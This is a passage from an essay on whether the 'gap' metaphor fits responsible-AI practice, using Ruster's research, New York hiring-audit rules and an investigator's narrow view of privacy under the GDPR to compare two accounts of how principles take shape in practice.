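One objection to this criticism is that it can be used to excuse failure. If principles gain their meaning in practice, a company that breaks a promise can say that its understanding of the promise has changed. Ruster's *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices* suggests a hive or a jazz duet as alternatives to the image of a gap. A duet shows two sides responding to each other, but it gives an outsider no obvious way to tell when one of them has broken a commitment.

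The gap metaphor also fits poorly when an organisation is still choosing its principles, because it makes little sense to say that the organisation has fallen short of them. In ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026), Ruster explains that the organisations in the doctoral research weren't building high-risk systems and had few legal duties beyond ordinary privacy and consumer law. They were therefore unusually free to choose their commitments. One start-up of three or four people spent about 18 months working out what to pledge, because it didn't want to promise something it couldn't do.

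Speaking of a gap makes much more sense when the duty is fixed in advance. A New York employer that uses a hiring tool covered by the city's law either publishes a bias audit or doesn't. "Gap" also seems a fair description of what a 1990s study cited by Ruster found. Most of the large American companies it studied had adopted ethics policies and codes, but they varied widely in how far they acted on them.

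E's treatment of privacy is useful for comparing the two views. E cared about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, only as a duty to protect data the company already held. But the law also requires organisations to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose. It allows conditional exceptions for detecting crime.

Someone who thinks in terms of a gap can compare what the law requires with what E described. E appears to have taken security seriously but rejected limits on collection. Do-Ngoc and Carmel don't establish whether E's company broke the law, or even which country's law applied to it. But the comparison shows that a regulator would need to ask what legal basis the company had, whose data it collected, and why it needed them, and wouldn't have to accept E's own definition of privacy.

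The view that principles take shape in practice better explains E's behaviour. Investigators value digital traces because they lead to victims, so E could see collecting them as part of the job and privacy as keeping them secure. Training E to respect privacy would probably change little, because E could truthfully reply that the company protected its data. Including someone like K when the team chooses its sources might help more, if that person had the authority to reject one.

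The second view doesn't have to excuse E either, because E's narrow version of privacy does badly on Moats's two questions. The people whose data E links may never find out, so they have little chance to complain. Once investigators have acted on a mistaken connection, deleting the data won't undo the harm.

One can accept much of the criticism and still use the word "gap". *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* does so, but argues that people have to work out together what a principle means in each setting, with support from lasting institutions. Do-Ngoc and Carmel similarly call for permanent arrangements that let affected people's knowledge change a design, and warn that consulting them may otherwise become another form of ethics washing. In E's case, that would mean consulting survivors and also sex workers and migrants, who are among those most likely to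 be hurt by a mistaken link.
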